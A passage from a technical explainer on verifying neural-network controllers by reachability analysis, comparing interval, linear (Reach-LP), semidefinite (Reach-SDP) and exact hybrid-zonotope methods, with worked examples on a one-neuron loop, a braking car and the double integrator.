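Now suppose the analyst keeps only the range of the control. The neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. If it could take any of these values in any state, the next state could be as low as −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 or as high as 3 − 0 = 3. The resulting interval is more than twice as wide as the true one, even though the range of the control is exact. The interval's lower end combines the state −1 with the control 3, but the network outputs zero in that state. Everett and colleagues reject this approach because, outside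 pathological examples, a controller doesn't apply both of its extremes in every state.

Next, let the measurement error v lie between −1 and 1. The observation now ranges from −2 to 4, and the lines become

y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ ⅔(y + 2).

For the upper limit, the next state is at most x − 0.5(x + v) = 0.5x − 0.5v. The worst error is v = −1, which makes the controller push too weakly, and the limit is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. For the lower limit, minus the next state is at most

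−x + ⅓(x + v + 2) = ⅔ − ⅔x + ⅓v.

The worst error here is v = 1, and the expression equals 5/3 at x = −1. The two facets have opposite worst errors because aBY has opposite signs for them.

| Measurement error | True set | Bound from the lines | Control as a free interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 1.5 | −1 to 1.5 | −2.5 to 3 |
| Up to ±1 | −1 to 2 | −5/3 to 2 | −3 to 3 |

The upper limit is still exact. A state of 3 with an error of −1 produces a control of 2 and a next state of 2, so the noise does raise the limit from 1.5 to 2. The lower limit is too low by 2/3. At x = −1, an error of 1 only raises the reading to zero, so the neuron stays off and the state remains at −1.

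Half of this excess comes from the looser relaxation. At y = −1, the upper line was zero without noise but is 2/3 for the wider range, and B halves this to 1/3. The other half comes from the noise term. An error of 1 can move the observation from −1 to 0, and the real neuron outputs zero at both values. The upper line has slope 2/3, however, so the error adds another 2/3 to the control and, after halving, another 1/3 to the bound.

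Treating "on" and "off" as separate cases removes the excess. If the neuron is off, the next state is x, which is at least −1. If it is on, the next state is 0.5x − 0.5v, which is also at least −1.

The maximisation also shows how conservative a facet might be. It gives a state and an error at which the bound reaches its limit, here x = −1 and v = 1. Running the real network for one step from that state with that error gives a next state that can occur, provided that X contains no unreachable states. The true limit must lie between that next state and the facet. In general, the facet exceeds the true limit by at most the gap between the chosen line and the network's real output at that observation, multiplied by the absolute entry of aB and summed over the controls. In this example the gap is 4/3 and the entry of aB is 0.5, which gives 2/3 again.

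### The braking car after one step

The effect of keeping the connection between observation and control is clearer with a second state coordinate. This example uses the two-neuron controller for the braking car, with the state measured from 20 metres and 10 metres per second, as before. To make the control's effect visible, one unit of output stands for 100 units of braking force, with the fixed level at zero. Then B is the column (0, −0.045) and c is (−0.5, −0.00021).

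For the earlier ranges (±0.6 metres in distance, ±1 metre per second in speed and an error of ±0.4 metres in the distance reading), the relaxation was

1.5 − 2.25y₁ + 1.75y₂ ≤ π(y) ≤ 3 − 1.5y₁ + 1.5y₂.

For the highest next speed, a = (0, 1) and aB = −0.045. Less braking means more speed, so the lower line applies, and

m = (0, 1) − 0.045 × (−2.25, 1.75) ≈ (0.101, 0.921).

The first entry is positive because the controller brakes less when the obstacle is further away. The second is a little below 1 because it brakes more when the car is faster. The bound is the sum of three parts:

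- The state contributes 0.6 × 0.101 + 1 × 0.921 ≈ 0.982.
- The distance error contributes 0.4 × 0.101 ≈ 0.041, with the sensor reading 0.4 metres too long.
- The constants contribute −0.045 × 1.5 − 0.00021 ≈ −0.068.

The total is 0.955, so the car's next speed is at most 10.955 metres per second. This is also the true maximum. A car that is 20.6 metres away at 11 metres per second, with a reading of 21 metres, gets exactly one unit of braking.

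The linear relaxation gives a better bound on the next state than interval arithmetic, even though its output range is poorer. Its lower line falls to −2.5 only when the measured speed is 9 metres per second, and for a car at 11 metres per second it never falls below 1. If the analyst used only the output ranges found earlier, the upper bound on the next speed would be 11.112 metres per second with the line's limit of −2.5, and 11.045 with the −1 from interval arithmetic. In both cases, the analyst could not rule out that the car would speed up.

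The upper line gives a lower bound of 8.865 metres per second on the next speed, while the true minimum is 8.910. At the state and error that determine this bound, the line allows three units of braking but the network outputs two. Each unit of braking lowers the next speed by 0.045 metres per second, which accounts for the difference.

With a perfect distance sensor, the same calculation gives a highest speed of 10.901 metres per second, which is also exact. The sensor error can therefore add 0.054 metres per second to the highest speed in one step.

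Bounding the next distance requires no relaxation, because braking during a step changes only the speed. For a = (1, 0), aB is zero, and the exact bounds on the next distance are 18.85 and 20.15 metres.

Suppose the analyst also knows that no car is both far away and fast, and expresses this as an extra facet on the current set, x₁ + 0.6x₂ ≤ 0.6 in the shifted coordinates. The set is no longer a box, so finding its highest next speed takes a linear program. The new facet cuts off the corner (0.6, 1), where the box formula put the worst state. With the linear program, the worst state is at the corner (0, 1), and the limit falls from 10.955 to 10.894 metres per second. The true maximum is 10.874. A gap remains because the lines still have to cover the whole box of observations, including those that only the excluded cars could produce.

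### Which directions to use

Each extra facet cuts away part of the outer bound but requires one more maximisation. The relaxation does not depend on a, so the analyst computes it once per step and uses it for every facet. Everett and colleagues bounded the double integrator's reachable sets with boxes, eight-sided polygons and 35-sided polygons. The sets shrank as the number of sides grew, while the computing time rose in proportion. They note that better directions would also tighten their results, but they do not say how to choose them.

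The derivation suggests one useful kind of direction. When aB is zero, the network drops out of the calculation and the relaxation adds no error to the facet. In the double integrator, with position p, velocity s and control u, one step gives

p(t+1) = p + s + 0.5u

s(t+1) = s + u.

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second eliminates u and gives 2p(t+1) − s(t+1) = 2p + s. Facets with normals (2, −1) and (−2, 1), which a box lacks, are therefore as tight as the current set allows, however loosely the lines fit the network.

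A plant with n state coordinates and k controls has at least n − k independent directions of this kind. Everett and colleagues also analysed a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state coordinates and three controls, which gives at least 267 such directions. But a polytope with facets only in these directions would extend without limit in the directions in which the controls push the state, so some facets must still depend on the network.

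### The plant as one more layer

The facet bound is closely related to the backward pass that produced the lines. The plant's equation is a weighted sum of the state, the control and the noise plus a constant, much like a network layer without an activation function. Li and colleagues point out that such a function, even with several inputs, is its own exact linear relaxation. A backward pass can therefore start from a x(t+1) instead of from the control. After it passes through the plant, the control's coefficients are the entries of aB, and the pass continues into the network as before.

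With one control and the same neuron lines, this gives the same bound as choosing between Ψ and Φ. With several controls it can be tighter. Suppose a robot turns at a rate equal to its left motor command minus its right one, and both commands include the same neuron's output with weight 1. The neuron then has no effect on the turn. But if the analyst bounds each command separately, the upper bound on the turning rate uses the neuron's upper line for the left command and its lower line for the right. For a neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 3, these lines differ by ¾(z + 1) − z, which reaches 1 at z = −1, so the bound includes a turn that the robot never makes. In a pass that starts from the turning rate, the neuron's coefficient is 1 − 1 = 0, so the neuron drops out.

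This approach needs a separate final pass for each facet. Most of the computation goes into finding the ranges of the hidden neurons, which are the same for all facets, so the extra passes usually add little.

Starting from the facet also makes it possible to choose the neurons' slopes for that facet. In the one-neuron loop without noise, let the current state lie between −2 and 1 instead of −1 and 3. The area rule then gives the lower line a slope of zero. This makes the control's lower bound zero in every state, so the upper bound on the next state is 1. With a general slope k, that upper bound is 1 − 0.5k. The best choice is k = 1, which lowers it to 0.5, the true maximum. The area rule doubles the bound because its line fits best at negative readings, while the highest next state comes from the largest positive reading.

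## How interval, linear, semidefinite and exact methods compare

A bound on the next state can only be tight if it pairs each state with the controls the network could output there. Interval methods lose this pairing. Linear methods approximate it with linear constraints, and semidefinite methods add constraints on products of variables. Exact methods preserve the pairing fully, but the computation they require can grow very quickly.

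The one-neuron loop with measurement noise v shows how the methods differ. Its next state is x − 0.5 ReLU(x + v), where x is between −1 and 3 and v is between −1 and 1.

| Method | What it keeps | Lower limit on the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | The range of the control | −3 |
| Linear | Two lines relating control to observation | −1.667 |
| Semidefinite | Quadratic relations | −1.125 |
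| Exact | Whether the neuron is on or off | −1 |

### Bounding the control first

Xiang and colleagues' *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* treats the network and the plant separately. At each sampling instant, it encloses the network's outputs in a box by applying interval arithmetic to small pieces of the input range, using simulations to decide where to split. A standard tool for differential equations then computes the plant's reachable states, with the control held constant until the next instant. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) had already handled the network and the plant in this order.

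With this separation, the network can have any common activation function, and the plant can be nonlinear if a suitable tool exists for it. Such tools also bound the state between sampling instants, whereas the discrete-time methods compared here bound it only at those instants. On a robotic-arm model, the simulations reduced the computation needed to bound the network's output to about 3% of what an earlier method needed for the same result.

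The drawback of interval methods is that they lose the pairing between each state and its control input, and no amount of splitting the network's input restores it. The resulting error can grow at every step. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller outputs u = −0.5x, so the state halves each time. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and an interval method bounds the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After five steps the true radius is 1/32, but the computed radius is about 7.6, which is 243 times as large. With two such coordinates, the computed area would be 59,049 times the true area. Linear bounds would be exact here because the controller is linear.

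### Reach-SDP and quadratic constraints

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab et al., 2020) describes the network by quadratic inequalities. It collects the state, the output of every neuron, the controls and the constant 1 at one time step into a vector z. Any quadratic inequality in these variables can then be written as zᵀMz ≥ 0, where M is a symmetric matrix.

The first conditions describe the current set. Each state in a polytope has a non-negative margin to every facet, so the product of any two margins is also non-negative. For x between −1 and 3, the margins are x + 1 and 3 − x, so (x + 1)(3 − x) ≥ 0.

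The next conditions describe the neurons. If s is a neuron's input and r its output, then r = ReLU(s) exactly when

r ≥ s, r ≥ 0 and r² = rs.

The equation means that r is either 0 or s, and the two inequalities select the larger. Hu and colleagues also relate every pair of neurons i and j:

(r_j − r_i)² ≤ (r_j − r_i)(s_j − s_i).

This holds because the outputs of two ReLUs never differ by more than their inputs, and never in the opposite direction.

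The last condition is the one to prove, a x(t+1) ≤ b for a single facet. The solver multiplies each known condition by an adjustable weight, which must be non-negative for an inequality and can have either sign for an equation. It looks for weights that satisfy

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

where M_in collects the weighted conditions on the current set, M_mid those on the network, and M_out represents 2(a x(t+1) − b). The symbol ⪯ 0 means that zᵀMz is never positive for the summed matrix M. For any real state and the network's real response to it, the first two terms are at least zero. The third therefore cannot be positive, which proves the facet.

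The summed matrix depends linearly on the weights and on b, so finding the smallest b is a semidefinite program. Each facet needs its own program, and the resulting polytope becomes the starting set for the next step. The method can compute an ellipsoid instead of a polytope. Some conservatism remains because the matrix inequality must hold for every vector z, including vectors that no run of the network produces.

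Hu and colleagues leave noise out of their model. An analyst could include it by adding v and w to z, with their limits as further conditions. In the one-neuron example, s = x + v is the reading. Any square is non-negative, so

(r − (s + 1)/2)² ≥ 0.

Expanding this and replacing r² with rs gives r ≤ (s + 1)²/4. The right side is a parabola that lies above the ReLU and touches it at s = −1 and s = 1. At s = 0 the parabola is at 0.25, while CROWN's upper line is at 1.33. The next state is therefore at least x − (x + v + 1)²/8, whose lowest value is −1.125, at x = −1 and v = 1. No other choice of weights gives a better lower bound in this example.

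The relations between neurons also make the method computationally demanding. For Hu and colleagues' quadrotor controller, which has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, z has 77 entries, including two for each control to represent the actuator limits. Each of the 2,415 pairs of ReLUs has its own weight. Hu and colleagues still used the method to prove that the quadrotor reaches its goal region after one second, or ten steps, without violating its limits. They also proved a six-step specification for a double integrator, using eight-sided polygons.

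### Exact sets with binary variables

Another approach represents each neuron's "on" or "off" state exactly. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) does this with hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous and binary variables. An ordinary zonotope is the set of all points c + Gξ, where c is the centre, G is a fixed matrix and every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations that ξ must satisfy. A hybrid zonotope also restricts some entries of ξ to the values −1 and 1. Each combination of these binary entries selects one constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope can describe a set with several separate pieces.

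The algorithm passes the set through the network one layer at a time. Applying a layer's weights and biases changes only c and G. For each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative, the algorithm cuts the set where that input is zero, sets the neuron's output to zero on the negative side, and joins the two parts with a new binary variable.

The next state is A times the current state plus B times the control. Zhang and Xu use the same ξ for both terms, so each state is paired only with its own control and the result is the exact reachable set. Treating the terms as two independent sets would lose this pairing again.

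A mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program with some whole-number variables, then checks whether this set meets an unsafe region. Because the set is exact, it meets the region if and only if some allowed starting state leads there.

Joining the two parts can add many binary variables. Each part has its own copy of all the existing ones, so every undecided neuron can double their number and add one. Ten undecided neurons can produce 1,023 binary variables in a single step, and five such steps could produce about 10¹⁵. An analyst can stop this growth by letting some binary variables take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the exact set into an outer bound. If all of them become continuous, the result is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the reachable set.

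Other exact encodings need not grow in this way. A standard one in mixed-integer programming uses a single binary variable δ for each undecided neuron. With l and u as the limits on the neuron's input, it adds two inequalities to r ≥ s and r ≥ 0:

r ≤ uδ and r ≤ s − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces r = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces r = s. The number of variables now grows only linearly with the number of neurons, although the solver may still have to search exponentially many combinations. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a hybrid zonotope can represent the network itself exactly. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) computes the exact sets of states that lead to a given target.

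Zhang and Xu's loop has no noise either, but box-bounded noise fits the format easily because each error adds one continuous entry to ξ.

### The double-integrator test of 2021

Everett and colleagues compared six methods on the double integrator over five steps, without noise. They call their own linear method Reach-LP. The controller had two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons each and was trained on 2,420 examples from a conventional controller that plans ahead by optimisation. To measure error, they divided the area of each outer bound by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, then subtracted 1.

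| Method | Time (seconds) | Error | Equivalent stretch of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN range of the control, then the plant | 0.023 | 654,556 | 809 times |
| Interval arithmetic with simulations, then the plant | 0.888 | 70,218 | 265 times |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 | 14 times |
| Reach-SDP with 16 cells | 670.26 | 12 | 3.6 times |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 | 40 times |
| Reach-LP with 16 cells | 0.263 | 34 | 5.9 times |

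The last column gives the square root of the area ratio, which is easier to picture than the error. Each cell is a piece of the starting set that the method tracks separately.

The method in the first row and Reach-LP both use CROWN's bounds on the network and take about the same time, but the first keeps only the range of the control, and its error is about 400 times as large. The simulation-guided method also bounds the control first, and its extra work on the control's range reduces the error far less than keeping each state paired with its control.

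Reach-SDP is tighter than Reach-LP but much slower. The caption to the published results gives a 4,000-fold difference in speed, while the times in the table give about 2,500. More than a factor of ten of this comes from Reach-LP's closed-form solution for boxes, since with a linear-program solver it is only about 190 times faster than Reach-SDP. Splitting the initial set into 16 cells made Reach-LP about six times tighter than unsplit Reach-SDP, and it was still about 160 times faster. Splitting also improved Reach-SDP, which had the smallest error of all with 16 cells.

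The gap in speed widens for deeper networks. With ten hidden layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP took less than 0.75.

Several features of the test make its errors hard to generalize to other systems. The controller steers the system towards the origin, so the true sets shrink and even a small excess can be large relative to them. Simulation can miss extreme states, which makes the reference box too small and the reported errors too large. The errors also grow with each step, and the published table does not specify which step its figures describe. The comparison used boxes for both methods, although Reach-SDP's original test on this plant used eight-sided polygons. Slanted facets would tighten the bounds from both methods, but perhaps not by the same amount.

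A bound only has to be tight enough to prove the specification. Everett and colleagues also asked whether the system stays out of an avoid set and ends in a goal set measuring 1 by 0.5. They report that Reach-LP and Reach-SDP with cells proved this. By "Reach-LP" they probably meant Reach-LP with cells, because they do not list Reach-SDP without cells, which gave tighter bounds than Reach-LP without cells.

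### Noise and many states

Only the quadrotor test includes noise, ±0.001 on the readings and ±0.005 on the state. Reach-LP bounded 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds, and its boxes contained the simulated positions. Reach-SDP, as published, gives no guarantee for a noisy system like this one.

The test shows that the method can handle both kinds of noise with little computation, but not how tight the bounds are. Everett and colleagues plot the three positions but not the three velocities, and they report no error figure for this system. They also compare only a run with both kinds of noise and a run with neither. The measurement error is a fifth of the process noise, so much of the growth in the boxes may come from the process noise. The guarantee applies to a discrete-time linear model, not directly to a real quadrotor.

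Their largest example models part of the International Space Station. Computing bounds for all 270 state coordinates took 25.34 seconds on average. The number of states is therefore not a serious obstacle for the linear method, since the closed-form solution needs only a few vector operations for each of the box's 540 facets. The published plot covers two coordinates and gives no error figure, number of steps or mention of noise. The example shows how long the computation takes, but not whether the bounds on the other 268 coordinates are tight enough to be useful.

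### Developments since 2021

Exact methods soon became competitive on small problems. In 2022, Zhang and Xu repeated the double-integrator comparison with Everett and colleagues' controller, but over only two steps and from a starting set of two separate boxes. Their exact method took 0.146 seconds. Reach-LP took 0.032 seconds with an error of 3.34, and Reach-SDP took 108.77 seconds with an error of 0.79. Using cells reduced Reach-LP's error to 0.23 but increased its time to 2.297 seconds.

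For this small network, the exact method was faster and tighter than Reach-SDP. Zhang and Xu measured these errors after two steps and against the exact set, so they are not comparable with the 2021 errors. Few binary variables accumulate in two steps, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods compare on longer runs or with larger controllers.

Linear bounds have improved as well. The 2021 figures come from plain CROWN and do not include methods such as α-CROWN and β-CROWN. Choosing the slopes for each facet or splitting neurons would reduce the error but take longer, so 1,590 does not reflect what linear methods can achieve now.

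*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) continues the work on quadratic descriptions of networks. In August 2026, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues presented in *(DNN)^2* a faster way to compute the doubly non-negative relaxation, a particularly tight kind of semidefinite bound. This relaxation represents every unknown as a non-negative quantity, such as a neuron's output or the margin to a limit, and requires the product of any two of these quantities to be non-negative too.

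The one-neuron loop shows why this helps. Reach-SDP's conditions gave a limit of −1.125 instead of −1, and the excess arose at x = −1. In that state the reading is s = v − 1, so the equation r² = rs becomes r² = −r(1 − v). Both r and 1 − v are non-negative, but Reach-SDP has no condition on their product. Requiring the product to be non-negative prevents r² from being positive, so r is zero and the excess at this state disappears.

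The extra conditions make the semidefinite program harder to solve. A standard solver works with a matrix whose number of entries grows with the square of the network's size. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues replace this matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the network's size. But the problem is then no longer convex, and a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally best, which could overstate the safety margin. They therefore search for a certificate proving that the solution is the best overall.

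They tested 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. Their method found the exact limit on the output in 95% of cases. In further tests with wider and deeper networks, the relaxation was exact in all but two instances. The two-column version found its optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture.

Finding a certificate still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete procedure does not yet scale. The networks were also small, untrained and outside any feedback loop. Since a linear plant adds only a linear equation, the same relaxation could in principle bound a facet of the next reachable set. It is not yet known whether the relaxation stays nearly exact for larger, trained networks.

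## Repeating the step and limiting the growth of error

The one-step bound turns a set of current states into a set that contains every possible next state. An analyst can then use that second set as the starting point for another step, and repeat this for as many steps as needed. The bounds stay sound, but they tend to loosen, because each step must also account for unreachable states that earlier approximations included.

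### The recursive algorithm

Everett and colleagues start with R̄(0) = X₀, the set of allowed starting states. For each step t from 0 to N − 1, their algorithm does the following:

1. Find a box Y(t) that contains every observation Cᵀx + v, for x in R̄(t) and v within its limits.
2. Compute the network's linear relaxation over Y(t).
3. For each facet direction aᵢ, compute the bound γᵢ on aᵢ x(t+1) over all states in R̄(t).
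4. Let R̄(t+1) be the set of all x with aᵢ x ≤ γᵢ for every i.

Induction shows that R̄(t) contains the reachable set R(t) at every step. At t = 0 both sets equal X₀. Suppose the claim holds at step t, and take any state x′ in R(t+1). Then x′ = A x + B π(Cᵀx + v) + c + w for some x in R(t) and some v and w within their limits. This x is also in R̄(t), so the observation Cᵀx + v lies in Y(t), where the lines are valid. The one-step bound then gives aᵢ x′ ≤ γᵢ for every facet, so x′ lies in R̄(t+1).

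The proof holds however tight or loose the earlier sets are. The analyst can also change the facet directions, the neurons' slopes or the whole bounding method from one step to the next, but must recompute the lines whenever the new observation box extends beyond the old one.

### The second step of the one-neuron loop

In the one-neuron loop, the next state is x − 0.5 ReLU(x + v), with x starting between −1 and 3 and v always between −1 and 1. The first outer bound ran from −5/3 to 2, while the true set ran from −1 to 2. At the second step the observation therefore lies between −8/3 and 3, and the lines become

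y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ (9/17)(y + 8/3).

The lines from the first step would no longer be valid. At y = −8/3 the old upper line, ⅔(y + 2), is negative, so it falls below the ReLU, which is zero there.

With the new lower line, the next state is at most 0.5x − 0.5v, which is 1.5 at x = 2 and v = −1. With the new upper line, the next state is at least x − (9/34)(x + v + 8/3). This lower bound is smallest at x = −5/3 and v = 1, where it equals −5/3 − 9/17, or about −2.20. The second outer bound therefore runs from about −2.20 to 1.5, while the true set runs from −1 to 1.5.

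The excess of 1.20 at the lower end consists of 0.67 carried over from the first step and 0.53 that is new. The 0.67 does not shrink because the neuron is off for every state below −1, whatever the noise, so these states do not change. Where the neuron is on, the state's effect on the next state is halved, so any excess carried over would be halved too.

| Step | True set | Outer bound |
|---|---|---|
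| 1 | −1 to 2 | −1.67 to 2 |
| 2 | −1 to 1.5 | −2.20 to 1.5 |
| 3 | −1 to 1.25 | −2.63 to 1.5 |
| 10 | −1 to 1.002 | −5.07 to 1.5 |

From the third step on, the upper limit is also loose. The negative states wrongly included in the bound have stretched the observation range so far downwards that the area rule switches the lower line's slope from 1 to 0. Keeping the slope at 1 would have given the exact upper limit of 1.25. Even then, the lower limit would never stop falling, though by smaller and smaller amounts, while the true set shrinks towards the interval from −1 to 1.

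### Why the bounds grow

Every step adds some relaxation error, because the lines don't match the network exactly. This error loosens the set, and a looser set gives a wider range of observations, which forces the lines further apart and makes the next set looser still.

Enclosing the reachable set in a box at every step adds error even when there is no network to approximate, a problem known as the wrapping effect. Suppose the plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, and the starting set is an upright square. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. The next step rotates this larger box, and the box enclosing it grows by the same factor. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long and 256 times the area.

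A box also discards the relationships between coordinates, so the next step has to include combinations that cannot occur, such as a braking car that is both at its closest and at its slowest. The history of each state would rule these out, but a box doesn't record it. If the sets were exact, the history would be unnecessary, since the definition of R(t+1) uses only the current set and the new noise.

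Some of the growth in the bound reflects real growth in the reachable set. Each step brings new measurement and process noise, and an outer bound has to cover its effects. Whether these effects build up depends on the closed loop. When the neuron is on, the state in the one-neuron loop becomes 0.5x − 0.5v. Each step adds at most 0.5 of new noise and halves the effect of the old state, so noise alone never moves the state by more than 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. If the loop multiplied the state by 1.1, the effects of the noise would grow without limit, and no better analysis could prevent it.

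Noise also indirectly limits how well the lines fit. A stabilising controller usually shrinks the set of states, which would improve the fit, but the observation range is never narrower than the noise box. Neurons can therefore stay undecided long after the states have settled.

### More facets and more flexible sets

Extra facets reduce wrapping because the set can follow the true shape more closely. An eight-sided polygon with facet directions at multiples of 45 degrees adds no error for the rotating square, because each facet turns into the next one. The worst rotation for a regular octagon is 22.5 degrees, where its facets must move outwards by 8% per step, compared with 41% for a square turned by 45 degrees.

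Computing time grows in proportion to the number of facets, so this becomes slow in high dimensions. Limiting the sum and difference of every pair of coordinates, as well as each coordinate separately, raises the number of facets from 2n to 2n² in n dimensions. The quadrotor, with six state coordinates, would need 72 facets instead of 12, and the 270-state space station model would need 145,800 instead of 540. Each bound would also require a linear program instead of the closed-form solution. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) chooses facets that adapt to the system instead of fixing them in advance.

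Zonotopes, the sets of points c + Gξ, can also follow a rotating set, because a rotation multiplies c and G and introduces no error. But each step's noise adds columns to G. For the noisy quadrotor, G would gain 12 columns per step, not counting any for the relaxation error. The analyst eventually has to replace the zonotope with a simpler one that contains it. *RAZeR* (2026) shows that doing this with boxes at every step brings the wrapping effect back. Its method therefore also estimates how much error each simplification will cause one step later, and uses that estimate to choose how to simplify the set.

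Methods based on Taylor models, which describe a set by a polynomial plus an error interval, face a similar choice. "Shrink wrapping" absorbs the interval into a new polynomial. This can make the set larger at first, but later steps can track the absorbed error symbolically. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) notes that the usual version adds large errors in high dimensions and proposes treating the physical states separately from the digital states of the controller's computation.

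### Several steps at once

The analyst can avoid computing intermediate sets by joining several steps into one computation. The plant's output at step 0 feeds the network at step 1, and so on up to step T. This unrolled computation takes the initial state and every step's noise, v(0), w(0), …, v(T−1), w(T−1), as inputs and returns x(T). Researchers call this one-shot or symbolic analysis, and call the step-by-step method recursive or concrete.

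A backward pass starts from a x(T) and works through each plant and network in turn until it reaches the inputs. It ends with a bound of the form

a x(T) ≤ m x(0) + Σ [p(t) v(t) + q(t) w(t)] + n,

where the sum runs over t = 0, …, T − 1. The row vectors p(t) and q(t) give the effect of each step's noise on the final facet. As in the one-step bound, the initial state and each noise entry can be set to their worst values separately. For the rotating square, the pass multiplies eight 45-degree rotations together and gets the identity matrix, so the eighth box is exact.

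*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) proves that one-shot bounds are at least as tight as recursive ones for methods that relax each layer separately, including backward linear bounds, linear programs and exact mixed-integer programs. The paper's model allows both measurement and process noise.

The proof writes both approaches as optimisation problems. In the recursive problem, an intermediate state only has to satisfy the facet inequalities of its outer bound, and a different trajectory may justify each facet. In the one-shot problem, a single trajectory has to pass through the intermediate state. Using that trajectory for every facet also satisfies all the recursive constraints. The recursive problem therefore allows a larger set of possibilities, so its worst case is at least as bad as that of the one-shot problem.

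One-shot bounds are not always strictly tighter. For the one-neuron loop, unrolling two steps with the same lines again gives −2.20 to 1.5. The lowest second state comes from the lowest first state, and the state has only one coordinate, so an interval loses no dependence between coordinates. The proof assumes that both approaches use the same relaxation for each neuron. If tighter ranges make the area rule choose a different slope, as in the third step above, the comparison no longer follows directly.

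The result also depends on the bounding method. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample that uses forward linear bounds, which propagate from the input towards the output. With these bounds, one-shot analysis of a network model of an oscillator was looser than recursion, but it was tighter with backward bounds. Their theorem also doesn't cover semidefinite methods that link neurons in different layers, such as Reach-SDP.

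One test of the one-shot approach used a cart that balances a pole. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons imitated the whole closed loop, and a linear program bounded each step of 0.05 seconds. The recursive boxes became too loose within the first eight steps, while the one-shot boxes remained informative for 30 steps. But computing eight steps took 161.3 seconds of solver time with the one-shot method and 3.1 seconds with the recursive one. A second test used a separate controller, disturbances of up to 0.05 and backward bounds that took less computation. The one-shot boxes were again tighter, but both kinds became too loose after three steps. The one-shot method removes the error from intermediate sets but not the error from bounding the neurons with lines.

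More facets narrow the difference between the two approaches. When Chen and colleagues replaced the oscillator's boxes with eight-sided polygons, the recursive sets moved closer to the one-shot sets.

With CROWN, the time needed to bound an unrolled graph grows with the square of the number of layers, so a ten-step graph takes about 100 times as long as one step, while ten separate steps take ten times as long. Chen and colleagues recommend unrolling as many steps as time and memory allow. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), which uses integer programs, identifies scalability as the main difficulty and omits from each program the parts of the model that cannot affect the quantity being bounded.

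A compromise is to compute bounds one step at a time mostly, but occasionally compute a set directly from one several steps earlier. *OVERT* (2021) used this mixture to prove a safety property of a pendulum for which one-step sets were too loose. In a harder example the improvement was smaller, partly because the queries became too large and the method had to return to boxes sooner. *TTT* (2024) automatically chooses how many steps to jump at once. It looks for the longest jump that fits a time budget, then makes jumps of at most that length until it reaches the final step.

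Unrolling can also represent noise that is the same at every step, because the analyst can feed a single noise input v into every step of the unrolled graph. Suppose an overcorrecting controller applies u = −2y, where y = x + v is the noisy measurement, to a plant whose next state is x + u. The next state is then −x − 2v, and the state after two steps is x(0) + 2v(0) − 2v(1). If the sensor error is constant, the two noise terms cancel and the plant returns exactly to its starting state. The recursive algorithm has to allow different errors at the two steps, so for errors of up to 0.1 it widens the set by 0.4 on each side.

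### Splitting the starting set

The bounding lines are tighter over smaller sets, so the analyst can cut X₀ into cells and run the algorithm on each one. Every trajectory starts in some cell, so at each step the union of the cells' outer bounds contains the reachable set.

Cutting the starting interval of the one-neuron loop at zero tightens the outer bound after two steps from between −2.20 and 1.5 to between −1.63 and 1.5. For the cell from −1 to 0, the observation lies between −2 and 1, and the lower limits after one and two steps are −1.33 and −1.63. For the cell from 0 to 3, they are −0.8 and about −1.43. The combined two-step bound takes its lower limit from the first cell and its upper limit from the second.

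Everett and colleagues offer two ways to choose the cells. The simpler is a uniform grid, as in the 16-cell test on the double integrator. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells.

Their other method uses simulations to decide where to cut. It simulates the system from random starting states and finds the box around the simulated states at each step. It then repeatedly halves the cell whose outer bounds extend furthest beyond these boxes. It doesn't cut a cell whose outer bounds lie entirely inside the boxes, because a finer analysis of that cell couldn't shrink the overall box. The simulations affect only the choice of cuts, so the final sets remain sound even if the simulations miss extreme states.

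Both methods scale poorly with dimension. Sixteen cells divide each of the double integrator's two coordinates into four intervals. Dividing the six-dimensional quadrotor's coordinates the same way gives 4,096 cells, which would take about seven and a half minutes at 0.11 seconds each. For the space station model, halving every coordinate once would produce 2²⁷⁰ cells, or about 10⁸¹. Guided cuts avoid unhelpful cells but do not prevent this growth when many coordinates matter.

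Noise also limits how much splitting the states can help, because the observation range is never narrower than the noise box. Even if a cell contains only one state, a sensor error of ±1 leaves a range of width 2, and neurons can still be active on part of that range and inactive on the rest.

For one step of the one-neuron loop, this does no harm, because the upper line touches the ReLU at both ends of the observation range and the largest control occurs at the upper end. As the cells shrink, the union of their bounds approaches the true set. With more neurons, a gap can remain. For example, a controller that computes ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 0.5) outputs the reading y when it is between 0 and 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for higher readings. If the state is exactly zero and the error is at most 1, the control never exceeds 0.5. But the first neuron's upper line and the second neuron's lower line give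 a bound of 0.75 at best, and splitting the set of states cannot improve it. Deeper networks can add similar gaps at each layer.

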